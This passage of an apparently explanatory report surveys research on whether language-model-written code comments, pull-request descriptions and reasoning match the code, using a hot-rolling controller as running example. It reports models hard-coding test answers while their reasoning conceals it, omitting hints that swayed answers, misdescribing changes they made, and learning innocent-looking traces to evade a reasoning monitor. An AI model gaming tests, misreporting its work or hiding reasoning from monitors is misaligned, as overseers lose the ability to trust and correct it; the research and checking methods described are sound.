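Kang and colleagues also checked 540 comments by hand. They had three models each describe 180 Java functions, and found inaccurate statements in at least half of the comments from StarCoder (an open model), a third of those from GPT-3.5 and a fifth of those from GPT-4. All three models are now very old, so these figures don't describe current models. Newer studies measure related things, but not exactly this.

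In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the reasoning that models write before their code. They gave 341 Python tasks to three reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25 (DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). Of these tasks, 230 required a single function and 111 required a new feature in an existing project. The models produced 1,023 pairs of reasoning and code, and the code passed its tests in 210 and failed in 813. Experts and students then judged whether the reasoning was correct.

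Zhang and colleagues report that 18.5% of the code was wrong despite correct reasoning, and that 11.9% of the reasoning was wrong even though the code was correct. The second figure is 25 of the 210 passing programs. The first is harder to reproduce, because their table lists 241 cases of correct reasoning and the code failed in 56 of them, which is 23%.

The average also hides a large difference between the two kinds of task:

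| | Correct reasoning | Code failed anyway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single functions | 182 | 12 | 7% |
| New features in a project | 59 | 44 | 75% |

On the harder tasks, correct reasoning did not reliably predict working code. A controller is usually a single function, which makes it more like the easier tasks, although the hot-rolling program has to balance more goals than most single functions do.

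These figures show only part of the disagreement between the reasoning and the code. Zhang and colleagues checked the reasoning against the task and the code against its tests, but did not directly measure whether the code followed the reasoning. In most cases where the code failed, the reasoning was also wrong, and the code may have followed it or made different errors. The annotators could also see the test results, which may have influenced their judgements of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 on the single functions, the match looks suspiciously exact, as they judged the reasoning correct in all 70 cases where the code passed and incorrect in all 160 where it failed.

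A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, with a description of the change for reviewers. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests from five AI coding agents and found a serious mismatch between description and change in 406, or 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

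The score is a rough check of whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file mentioned match those changed, and whether the wording suits the type of task. On 600 pull requests that people had labelled, 74% of the mismatches it flagged were real, but it found only 55% of the clear mismatches. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of clear mismatches would be about 2.4%. This estimate leaves out smaller errors, since a description with one wrong threshold would normally pass.

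Gong and colleagues then sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand. The most common fault, at 45%, was describing changes that the agent had not made. Another 22% understated the change. Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80% of the rest. Some of this gap may come from agents that failed at the task and left a placeholder description.

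Human-written documentation has errors too. Xu and colleagues found false or unimplemented statements in developers' documentation for at least 11% of 1,991 functions. Together with Mahmud and colleagues' results on small models, these studies suggest that the error rate depends heavily on the model, the task and what counts as an error. None of them measured errors in controller rationales from the strongest current models, so an engineer shouldn't use any of these percentages as the error rate for a particular design.

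### Why similar wording is weak evidence

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026), a second study of pull requests, seems more encouraging. It compared descriptions with edits in 24,014 pull requests by AI agents and 5,081 by people, using CodeBERT, a model that turns text or code into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Two pieces about similar things should get similar lists, and a score near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction. The agents averaged 0.94 and the people 0.93.

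This shows that the descriptions are about the right topic, but not that they are true. For example, one summary of a thermostat might say "heater on below 19 °C, off above 21 °C" and another "heater off below 19 °C, on above 21 °C". The second reverses the thermostat's behavior but uses exactly the same words. A measure that only counts words, as one of Ogenrwot and Businge's other measures does, would give both summaries the same score against any program. Embeddings take some account of word order, but swapping a single word or changing a number may barely change them.

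Even the worst match among the agents' pull requests scored 0.72 with CodeBERT, so a high score is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. Ogenrwot and Businge don't report how a description scores against somebody else's edit, so it is hard to tell how good 0.94 is. They also studied only merged pull requests. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers reject most of the badly described ones, so the sample probably lacked the worst cases.

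Two other studies found that similarity was a poor detector of false text. Kang and colleagues found no significant relation between CodeBERT similarity and the accuracy of GPT-3.5's comments. Among StarCoder's comments, accurate ones tended to score lower than inaccurate ones. Gong and colleagues tried a newer embedding model, which flagged 60% of all pull requests as mismatched. In the labelled sample, only 8% of the pull requests it flagged were actually mismatched.

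### How well automatic checkers perform

Xu and colleagues found that language models raise far too many alarms when asked whether documentation matches code. With ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91% of functions as inconsistent with their documentation, and Llama 3.1 flagged 90–97%. Many alarms were for under-promises, because the models listed every detail that the documentation left out.

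Their own tool, DocPrism, has the model sort each discrepancy into a category, and then ordinary software discards the under-promises. This cut the share of functions flagged to 17%, and 63% of the flags were correct. Their figure for developer-written documentation, about 11%, is the product of these two numbers. It is a minimum because it excludes discrepancies the tool missed.

Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, start from what the program does. Their tool generates tests that record a function's current output for various inputs, then has a language model judge whether each output fits the documentation. It also has the model judge the opposite result. If the model accepts both "the output is X" and "the output is not X", the contradictory answers cancel out. The model can also answer that the documentation is too vague to settle the matter. In 9,482 cases, 72% of the mismatches the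 tool reported were real, and it found 48% of all real mismatches.

Lee and colleagues planted bugs in the code to make half of those cases inconsistent, but real mismatches are rarer. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 cases are inconsistent, in line with Xu and colleagues' 11%, and that the tool makes errors at the same rates as before. It would find about 53 of the 110 and raise about 166 false alarms among the other 890, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

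Checkers can also do much worse on real code than on test collections. Xu and colleagues ran C4RLLaMA, a model trained specifically for this task, on a standard collection that pairs documentation with code from a different version of the same program, and 83% of its alarms were right. On Java functions with their actual documentation, only 8% were right. The share of correct alarms for DocPrism fell from 78% to 58%.

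Judging a reasoning trace seems harder than judging a comment. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 219 pairs of traces, one sound and one flawed, for the same programming problem. GPT-4 Turbo picked the sound one 64% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 67% (guessing gives 50%). Zhang and colleagues asked reasoning models to find faulty traces, and on the single-function tasks a lone model detected fewer than 9% of them. A debate between three models raised this to between 29% and 44%. They also report a "precision" of 5–13% for the debates, but those percentages work out as shares of the same totals as the detection rates (for instance, 20 of 160, where the detection rate is 68 of 160). So they can't be the share of alarms that were right, and may instead count the cases where the debate also identified the correct fault.

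Most of these checkers ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current models would very likely do better. But at the 11% mismatch rate, a checker that is right 95% of the time on both matching and mismatched cases would raise about 45 false alarms for every 105 correct ones, and it would miss a few real mismatches. For one controller that somebody is about to install, it makes more sense to use a checker to suggest claims and tests, and then run the tests.

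### Checking claims about the plant

A rationale also contains claims that reading the code cannot settle. For example, "This is the safest action here" is a claim about the plant, so testing it requires a model of the plant.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested how well language models judge such claims. A model checker is a program that works through every state of a finite model of a system and computes exact probabilities. For each state $s$, it finds $V(s)$, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. For each action $a$, it finds $Q(s,a)$, the same probability if the controller takes $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. This gives everyday claims an exact meaning:

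- "$a$ is the best action here" is true if no other action has a higher $Q(s,a)$.
- "There is no way to succeed from here" is true if $V(s) = 0$.
- "Every successful run passes through this state" is true if blocking the state reduces the probability of success from the start to zero.

Gross and Spieker built seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle, a factory schedule and a dam whose water level must stay within safe bounds. They asked three open models up to 20 questions of each kind, choosing states where they expected mistakes. Qwen3.5 answered 85% correctly and Gemma 4 31B 70%. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, got 43%, below the 51% for random answers. On randomly chosen states, it did about as well as guessing.

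The averages hide weaknesses that matter for industrial control. Qwen3.5 was almost perfect on the river-crossing puzzle, which is famous and was probably in its training data. It scored 74% on the dam and 59% on the factory schedule, where random answers scored 53%. When asked for the best action in the schedule, it was right only 25% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model that confuses good and bad actions this way can't reliably explain a controller, even if its explanation is fluent.

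A good score doesn't mean that a given explanation is right, because the questions concern the best possible behaviour in each environment, and the models answered in a fixed format instead of writing a rationale. Gross and Spieker note that the same approach could check claims about a particular controller. The model checker would follow that controller's choice in each state instead of looking for the best one.

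The hot rolling problem is too large for this as it stands. Thickness, temperature and grain size vary continuously, and before each pass the controller chooses from more than 424,000 combinations of reduction, waiting time and speed, even if the mask rules many of them out. An engineer could build a coarser model, but the verdicts would then apply to that model.

The simulator is a more practical way to check the comments marked untestable from the code. To check "slow for safety", an engineer can start PyRolL twice from the same state, roll once at speed level 2 and once at level 5, and compare the force and torque. Comparing a heavy reduction with a moderate one in the same way would show whether "heavy refinement" leaves finer grains. Each run takes well under a second, so the engineer can repeat the comparison for many thicknesses and temperatures. The results depend on the simulator's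 accuracy, but they are still better evidence than the comment.

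## Testing whether the stated reasoning produced the code

A rationale can pass every check against the code and still give a wrong account of why the model wrote that code. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from arithmetic. Researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, while it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table that responded to sums of the form "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the method it described is valid, but the description left out the lookup.

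The same thing can happen with a controller. Suppose the model had written that the hot-rolling program uses a single finishing pass to give the slab less time to cool. That explanation would agree with the code and make metallurgical sense. But the model had also seen the reward code, which deducts 5 points for every pass, and the finishing rule doesn't show which consideration led to it.

Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the causes that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it need not report every internal computation. Even this is hard for a language model, because it computes along many routes at once, while its text gives a single sequence of steps. Still, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, Barez and colleagues classed 217 as relying on it as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous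 robots.

### Three conditions

Jia, Benton and Easley, in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the problem into three conditions. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the reasoning and $A$ the answer, which here is the controller's code.

- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer. In symbols, $H(A \mid C)$ is low, where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the reasoning is known.
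- Completeness: the prompt adds nothing further. In symbols, $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, where $I$ is the information that the prompt gives about the answer beyond what the reasoning already gives.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer. In the notation of causal inference, $p(A \mid P, \mathrm{do}(C = c))$ varies with $c$, where "do" means that somebody sets the reasoning to $c$ instead of letting the model write it.

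Take the thermostat again. Suppose an engineer requests many thermostat programs, each prompt contains an example with one of eight equally likely pairs of thresholds, and the model copies the pair it sees. If the summary only ever recommends "a gap between the thresholds", a reader still faces eight possibilities, so $H(A \mid C) = \log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The prompt would settle the matter, so

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) = 3 - 0 = 3 \text{ bits}.$$

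The summary is neither sufficient nor complete. If it stated the two numbers, both quantities would fall to zero and it would pass, even though it still wouldn't mention the example the numbers came from. Completeness in this sense therefore requires the text to include the information, but not its source. If the model had settled on the numbers before it wrote the summary, rewriting the summary might change nothing, and the text would then fail only on necessity.

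A rationale can also satisfy the formulas without explaining the code. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method, similarly defines reasoning as faithful when the instruction influences the answer only through the reasoning. It warns that forcing the reasoning to determine the answer from the start can produce traces that just reveal the answer. In the extreme case, a controller's "rationale" would contain the whole program and no reasons.

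Anyone with the model's weights can estimate these properties without rerunning the model. One of the measures that Jia and colleagues propose calculates how sensitive the answer is to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the text before it. Adding up the sensitivities separately over the prompt, the reasoning and the answer gives three totals, $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The share that falls on the reasoning is

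$$\frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

A high share suggests that the answer depended more on the reasoning than directly on the prompt. As a check, Jia and colleagues compared two open models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, and the sensitivity measure ranked them in the same order. This is fairly weak support, since a random ranking of two models would be right half the time. Another of their measures of necessity ranked them in the opposite order.

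Siboni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's API, so they could not examine its weights. An engineer with only API access has to change the text and run the model again.

### Running the tests on a controller

This is easy to test in the hot-rolling search, because the model chooses a strategy before it writes the program. An engineer can interrupt the process after that choice, change the strategy and ask for the code again.

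The engineer first needs a baseline, because the code will vary even if nobody changes the strategy. Some of Siboni and colleagues' searches ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words considerably random. Trivial changes to a prompt can also alter the code. In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B the same scheduling task twice, the second time with irregular capital letters. The first plan put every task in a queue ordered by duration, and the resulting program never used the start times. The second plan kept a clock and chose among the tasks that had already started. If an engineer had edited the reasoning between those two runs, the edit would have appeared to have a large effect.

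So a reasonable design is to generate about 20 programs with the strategy unchanged and 20 more for each change to it, then run them all on the same slabs. Comparing what the programs do is better than comparing their code, since two very different programs can choose the same passes. The 30-iteration searches took a median of 40 minutes, including strategy writing and simulation, so 100 new programs would take a little over two hours at that pace.

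| Change | Condition tested | Result that counts against the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the strategy or scramble its words | Necessity | The programs behave as before |
| Replace it with a strategy that the model rejected | Necessity | The programs still follow the original strategy |
| Give the strategy to another model without the reward code or the metallurgy notes | Sufficiency | The programs differ widely |
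| Keep the strategy but cut the penalty per pass from 5 points to 0.5 in the prompt | Completeness | The finishing rule changes although the strategy has not |
| Plant a recognisable number in the prompt | Completeness, and whether the text admits it | The number appears in the code and the text never mentions its source |

Scoring each rule separately makes sense because the strategy might account for the waiting times while the reward formula accounts for the finishing pass. Suppose 18 of the 20 baseline programs finish in a single pass. If 17 of 20 still do so without the strategy, the strategy made no visible difference to that rule, but a drop to 5 would clearly show an effect.

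If deleting part of the stated reasoning leaves the program unchanged, the reasons in that part could still have been the real ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that works out the square root of 144. Deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" leaves the answer at 12, because the model can reach it by other routes. In the same way, a model that has lost its rolling strategy can rebuild it from the metallurgy notes, possibly in reasoning that the engineer never sees. The deletion would then show only that the program didn't depend on that piece of text.

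A positive result can also mislead. Scrambled text is unlike anything the model would write, so the code may change just because the input is strange. The rejected strategies largely avoid this problem because the model wrote them for the same prompt, minutes before writing the code. They are also about as long as the strategy they replace, so any difference in the programs should come from the content.

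The planted number should be harmless and unlikely to arise by chance, such as a wait of 37 seconds in an example schedule. If 37 appears in the programs only when the example contains it, the example influenced the code, and the engineer can check whether the strategy mentions it. The engineer can test a stated reason in a similar way. If the strategy attributes its large early reductions to the grain-size target, the engineer can change that target in the brief and request a new design. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument for such tests, which is that many failures of language models, including unfaithful reasoning, appear only when somebody compares answers to related prompts.

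### Scrambled and borrowed reasoning

No published study has run this whole set of tests on a controller, but researchers have run experiments on other kinds of code. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in six configurations on 304 questions about databases. The models had to answer each question with one program in SQL and another in Python. In the ordinary condition, the model wrote eight steps of reasoning in English before the code. In three others, the researchers put text into the prompt instead: scrambled steps about the right question, coherent steps for the wrong question, or filler about everyday tasks.

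Changing the reasoning steps hardly affected accuracy. Compared with the model's own coherent steps, accuracy was 0.16 percentage points higher with scrambled steps, 0.49 points lower with steps for the wrong question, and 0.36 points lower with filler, averaged over the six configurations and both languages. None of these differences was statistically detectable.

The experiment can't establish that the models ignore their reasoning. Coherent steps improved on no steps by only about 1.3 points, so scrambling them could remove little benefit. The models could also write steps of their own after the inserted text. Leelar and colleagues measured how many programs were correct, so they would not have detected an inserted plan that changed the programs but not the number of correct ones. They also ran each case only once and point out that they inserted new text instead of editing a rationale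 the model had written.

Other results show that a plan can influence code. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, supplied plans to six models, from a 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-5. When the plans followed the same template, those written by GPT-5-mini led to 7.5% more programs passing their tests than those written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Some poor plans led to worse results than no plan, which would be hard to explain if the models had ignored them.

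The two studies are compatible, because a plan from a different model can bring in an idea the programmer model lacked. In the hot-rolling search, the same model writes the strategy and the code from the same prompt, so the strategy may contain little that the model could not supply again. But balancing grain size, temperature and load is harder than most database questions, and Barez and colleagues describe a view that written steps are a real part of the computation when a task is too hard to do without them. They also cite experiments in which meaningless filler improved performance, apparently because the extra text gave the model more room to compute. So even if hot-rolling programs got worse without a strategy, that wouldn't prove that the model had used the strategy's content, and swapping in a rejected strategy is the better test.

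### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues popularised the planted cue in 2023. They arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern without mentioning it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long trace before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

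In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the cases that a judge model assessed. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

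The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and on how Young counted. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
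| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint probably comes from traces that mention the professor's opinion but then present the answer as the model's own conclusion. A phrase search would count such a trace as acknowledging the hint, but a strict judge would not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its figure in the earlier study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The results vary too much for an engineer to apply a published percentage to a controller, but models fail to acknowledge hints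 often enough to make testing worthwhile.

By a rough keyword count, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, which may be too strong, because a final answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short, and the prompt was to select an option, not to list influences. Whatever the cause, a design summary is part of the final answer and may also omit an influence that appears in the trace. An engineer who can obtain the trace should look there for a planted number before concluding that the model concealed it.

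The hint about the automatic grader is the closest to the hot-rolling prompt, which showed the model exactly how the simulator would score its work. But Siboni and colleagues wanted the model to maximise that score and asked it to justify its choice of strategy in terms of the reward, so citing the 5-point penalty would be following instructions. Because of this request, the hot-rolling log probably contains more explicit evidence of the reward's influence than a rationale would if an engineer had asked for one in terms of metallurgy.

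### Lookup tables and training for openness

Multiple-choice hints are artificial, but Jia and colleagues also studied a shortcut that could plausibly turn up in a controller. They trained Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. Each model received the faulty code and some tests, and training rewarded it for passing those tests. It could earn the reward by fixing the fault, or by writing a lookup table that recognises each test input and returns the expected output without repairing the program.

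The models learned the shortcut. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the visible tests rose quickly to nearly 1, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 0.32. After standard training, the reasoning almost never mentioned the tables. In one printed example, the task is to search a large grid for a smaller pattern, and the prompt includes an instruction not to hard-code the test inputs. The reasoning lists generic problems such as empty input and proposes comparing the grids with a sliding window. The code instead checks whether the input is case 1, case 2 and so on, and returns the stored answer.

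Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the training, meant to discourage a direct path from prompt to answer. All four keep the reward the same and change how the model learns from it.

| Training change | How it works | Effect on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Update mask | While the training computes an update, the answer can't draw on the prompt directly | Reveals the tables much more often |
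| Gradient mask | The computation stays the same, but the learning signal can't pass along the direct path | Still almost never reveals them |
| CoT gradient | Only the reasoning part of the text directly adjusts the weights | Reveals them most consistently |
| FACT | The training disturbs the model's internal picture of the prompt, which makes it less reliable to lean on | Reveals them much more often |

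None of the four methods stopped the cheating. The hidden-test rate stayed at around 0.32 with each, and the larger model followed the same pattern. The three successful changes only made the shortcut easier to see in the reasoning.

"Reveals" also has a narrow meaning here, since the main measure counts a trace as open if it contains the lookup code. In the printed example, one of the modified models correctly describes the faults in the original program, then presents a lookup table as the corrected version. A reader who checks the code in the trace will find the table, but the sentence introducing it is still false. This resembles the problem *CASE* warns about, in which the reasoning passes because it contains the answer. However, Jia and colleagues got similar results when they asked a language model to judge whether the reasoning exposed the shortcut.

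They found the same split between openness and behaviour in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model was about as likely to follow the hints after CoT gradient as after standard training. But after CoT gradient, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint contained the hinted value, while such mentions became rarer over the course of standard training. In a simpler arithmetic task, where the training prompts contained hints that were right 75% of the time, CoT gradient also made the model more accurate when the hint was wrong. So the method sometimes changes what the model does, but not reliably.

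Training that rewards innocent-looking reasoning is riskier. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces while they kept cheating. A clean rationale from a model trained this way would be very weak evidence that the model hadn't cheated.

An engineer who buys access to a model usually can't choose how its developer trained it, but insisting on code can still help. In the lookup-table experiment, the shortcut was missing from the reasoning but plainly visible in the program. The equivalent for hot rolling would be a controller that recognises the eight search scenarios and plays back a stored schedule for each. A reader would notice the eight sets of exact numbers, but a shortcut spread over several tuned thresholds would be much harder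 to spot.

### Correct information inside the model

Another idea is to train the model so that its internal state contains program-verified facts while it writes the rationale. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) call this verifier-coupled reasoning in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. The model writes an explanation followed by a short structured claim, for example that an algorithm's running time grows with the square of the input size. A separate program supplies the correct value of the claim. During training, a simple classifier predicts this value from the model's internal activity over the words of the explanation, and training adjusts the model to make the prediction easier.

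It worked very well by its own measure. On twelve kinds of claim about code, this coupling between internal activity and correct claims reached 98.6%, compared with 28.6% without the extra training. But the explanations were still wrong. Given selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item, the model produced the correct structured claims alongside the explanation "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a further experiment with GPT-2, the coupling reached 100%, but the explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

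These models were very small by current standards. GPT-2, used in that further experiment, dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, and others in the study had only two to four layers. More importantly, the researchers had trained the models on explanations that did not match the code, so it's no surprise that the models wrote mismatched explanations. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have shown what caused the models' answers.

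The extra training acts on the model's internal activity and doesn't directly reward true sentences. When Ananthula and Kumarappan made it up to 10,000 times stronger, the explanations did not improve. If a supplier reported that a probe had found the correct safety limits inside its model, that would be no reason to trust what the design summary says about safety limits. The engineer would still have to check that sentence against the code, though in the selection-sort case a quick look would be enough.

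### Whether the engineer needs the real reason

If the tests show that a strategy had little to do with the code, one response is that this hardly matters and the design should be judged on its merits, because nobody can inspect a human designer's thoughts either, and people also invent reasons after the fact. Barez and colleagues report a version of this view from medicine, that a textbook explanation can help a doctor check a diagnosis even if the model reached it by matching similar cases.

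The argument is stronger for controllers than for diagnoses, because the engineer has the complete decision rule and can run it. The best hot-rolling program, for example, passed all three safety proofs that Siboni and colleagues attempted, but failed to finish 5 of 42 jobs outside the range of the search. They traced one of these failures to the 15-nanometre remainder. Even an honest account of the model's reasons would almost certainly have left this out, since there is no sign that the model considered it. The researchers found the fault by running the program on unfamiliar jobs.

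The opposing view is that an unstated shortcut predicts failure outside the tests. The repaired programs looked nearly perfect on the visible tests, but anyone who knew that the model had written a lookup table would have expected the poor results on the hidden ones. Barez and colleagues also reject the comparison with human designers. They argue that in critical fields, people can check a human's account against documents and professional licences. They add that training can teach a model to keep its stated reasons separate from what drives its behaviour, which doesn't normally happen to people, and that researchers may legitimately look inside a model but not inside a person. Looking inside isn't yet a practical option, however, because, as they acknowledge, the available tools don't scale to the largest models.

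The first side has the better case on whether to accept or reject a controller, because the truth of the stated reason doesn't affect whether the program is safe. But a design's merits include its behaviour in situations that nobody has simulated, and there the reason for a rule is useful evidence. The hot-rolling program starts to lengthen its waiting time when the slab is more than 25 K too hot. That threshold should suit other jobs with the same steel if it reflects how the steel behaves, but it may suit only the eight scenarios used in the search if the search chose it because it happened to score well on them. An engineer who can't find out which explanation is true can still simulate jobs on which the two would lead to different results.

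The real reason for a design matters most when the engineer wants the model to produce a different one. If the single finishing pass comes from the 5-point penalty, rewriting the metallurgy notes to recommend two gentle passes may achieve nothing, and the engineer should change the reward instead. The model's explanation could easily give the wrong cause. The engineer could find the cause without relying on the explanation by changing the penalty and the notes separately and having the model write several new programs after each change.

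## Reading the controller code, with and without the rationale

An engineer can judge most of a controller from its code, without knowing why the model wrote it that way. There are six things to look for, in roughly this order, because judging a threshold requires first knowing what the number measures.

1. Inputs and units: which measurements the program uses, which it ignores, and what each number means.
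2. Stored state: anything the program keeps from one decision to the next. If it keeps something, the same measurements can lead to different actions, and testing single decisions isn't enough.
3. Branches and their conditions, in the order that the program reaches them. An early return skips everything below it.
4. Thresholds: where each number comes from, and how much the action changes when a measurement crosses it.
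5. Default actions: what the program does when none of its conditions hold. A failed sensor can lead here too, because in Python every greater-than or less-than comparison with the special value "not a number" is false.
6. Output limits: the largest and smallest actions that the program can return, and whether the program or the software around it enforces them.

A units mistake can make an otherwise correct controller fail. The best hot-rolling program from Siboni and colleagues compares the rolling force with a limit of 4,000,000 newtons. If a mill's sensor reported kilonewtons, a force near that limit would reach the program as about 4,000, and the program would treat it as almost no load and choose its fastest speed.

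The listing of that program shows no stored state, but a later program from the same search contains a PID controller, a standard design that reacts partly to accumulated error, and keeps its state in a global variable. Unless something resets the variable, the first pass on a new slab depends on how the previous slab went. However, a program that has no memory and uses only the slab's current state will request the same pass again if the slab is unchanged, which is how the stall on the 2 mm job lasted until the episode ended.

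### The three blocks of the hot-rolling program

The program returns three numbers: the reduction in tenths of a millimetre (200 means 20 mm), the wait in seconds and the speed level. The finishing rule comes first and sets all three when it applies, so the blocks below it affect only earlier passes.

In those passes, the reduction depends on grain size. The program picks a strain, which measures how much the pass deforms the steel, and converts it into a thickness. For a slab that goes from thickness $h_0$ to $h_1$, the strain is $\varepsilon = \ln(h_0/h_1)$, so the pass removes

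$$h_0 - h_1 = h_0\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon}).$$

With a target grain size of 12 µm, this gives:

| Current grain size | Strain | Share of thickness removed | On a 60 mm slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 24 µm | 0.8 | 55% | 33.0 mm, which the mask cuts to 30 mm |
| Above 12 µm, up to 24 µm | 0.4 | 33% | 19.8 mm |
| 12 µm or less | 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.7 mm |

A metallurgist could confirm the formula, which is standard, and the general idea of deforming coarse-grained steel more heavily to refine it. The jumps are more questionable. When the grain size falls from 12.1 to 11.9 µm, the reduction drops from 19.8 to 5.7 mm. The simulator reports grain size exactly, but a mill would normally have to estimate it, and the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 0.2 µm. When Siboni and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the measurements, the scores fell, but every simulated job still finished.

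The waiting time depends only on temperature. If the slab is no more than 25 K above its target temperature, the wait is 1 second. If it is hotter than that by an excess of $\Delta T$ in total, the wait in seconds is

$$5 + 35 \cdot \min\left(\frac{\Delta T - 25}{125},\, 1\right).$$

A slab that is 26 K too hot therefore waits about 5.3 seconds, and one that is 150 K or more too hot waits 40 seconds, although the controller could choose up to 120. A metallurgist could confirm that hotter slabs should wait longer. But grains also grow during the wait, and this block ignores grain size, so a 40-second wait could undo some of the refinement from the previous pass. The metallurgist could judge whether it would at these temperatures. The finishing pass is also worth questioning, because it always comes with a 1-second wait, even if the slab is still 100 K too hot.

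The speed block chooses level 2 when the force is above 2.8 million newtons, level 6 when it is below 1 million, and level 5 otherwise. A metallurgist could confirm that rolling more slowly tends to reduce the force, since hot steel resists fast deformation more strongly. (Slower rolling also gives the rolls longer to chill the slab, which works the other way.)

The first pass is odd, though, because the force reading comes from the previous pass. Before the first pass, the simulator supplies −100 newtons as a placeholder, which the program treats as a very low force, so it chooses level 6. On the nominal job, the slab therefore gets the top speed together with the largest permitted reduction, 30 mm. This may be fine, because the steel is at its hottest and softest, but the comment on that line, "fast for throughput", doesn't mention this combination. If a broken force sensor stuck at zero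 later in the job, the program would also choose level 6. If the sensor returned "not a number", the program would choose level 5, which isn't the cautious choice either.

None of the three blocks uses torque, although the controller receives a torque reading before every pass. Since 11 of the program's 13 load violations were for torque, a metallurgist would probably want to start with torque.

### How well people understand what they read

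There is little published evidence that people can read such programs. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review programs that MLES had produced. The students said they could understand the code and found the detailed comments particularly helpful. Their answers are mildly encouraging, but they measure how well the students felt they understood the code.

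A better test would give people a set of measurements and ask what the controller will do. Someone who believed the hot-rolling comment about splitting the last reduction might well report understanding the code, but would predict a 10 mm pass where the program makes a 20 mm one. Another good test is to plant a fault. For instance, swapping the two terms in the temperature difference would make the program wait longest when the slab is already too cold. Researchers could then compare how many readers find the fault with the comments and without them.

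*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) shows that people can feel they understand a model's reasoning trace much better than they do. In the study, 80 people with university degrees answered 50 questions about traces that two open models had written while solving grade-school maths problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion made the model write something different in place of the target.

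Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a technical background nor spending longer on a question helped, and participants who expected to do well did no better than the rest. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

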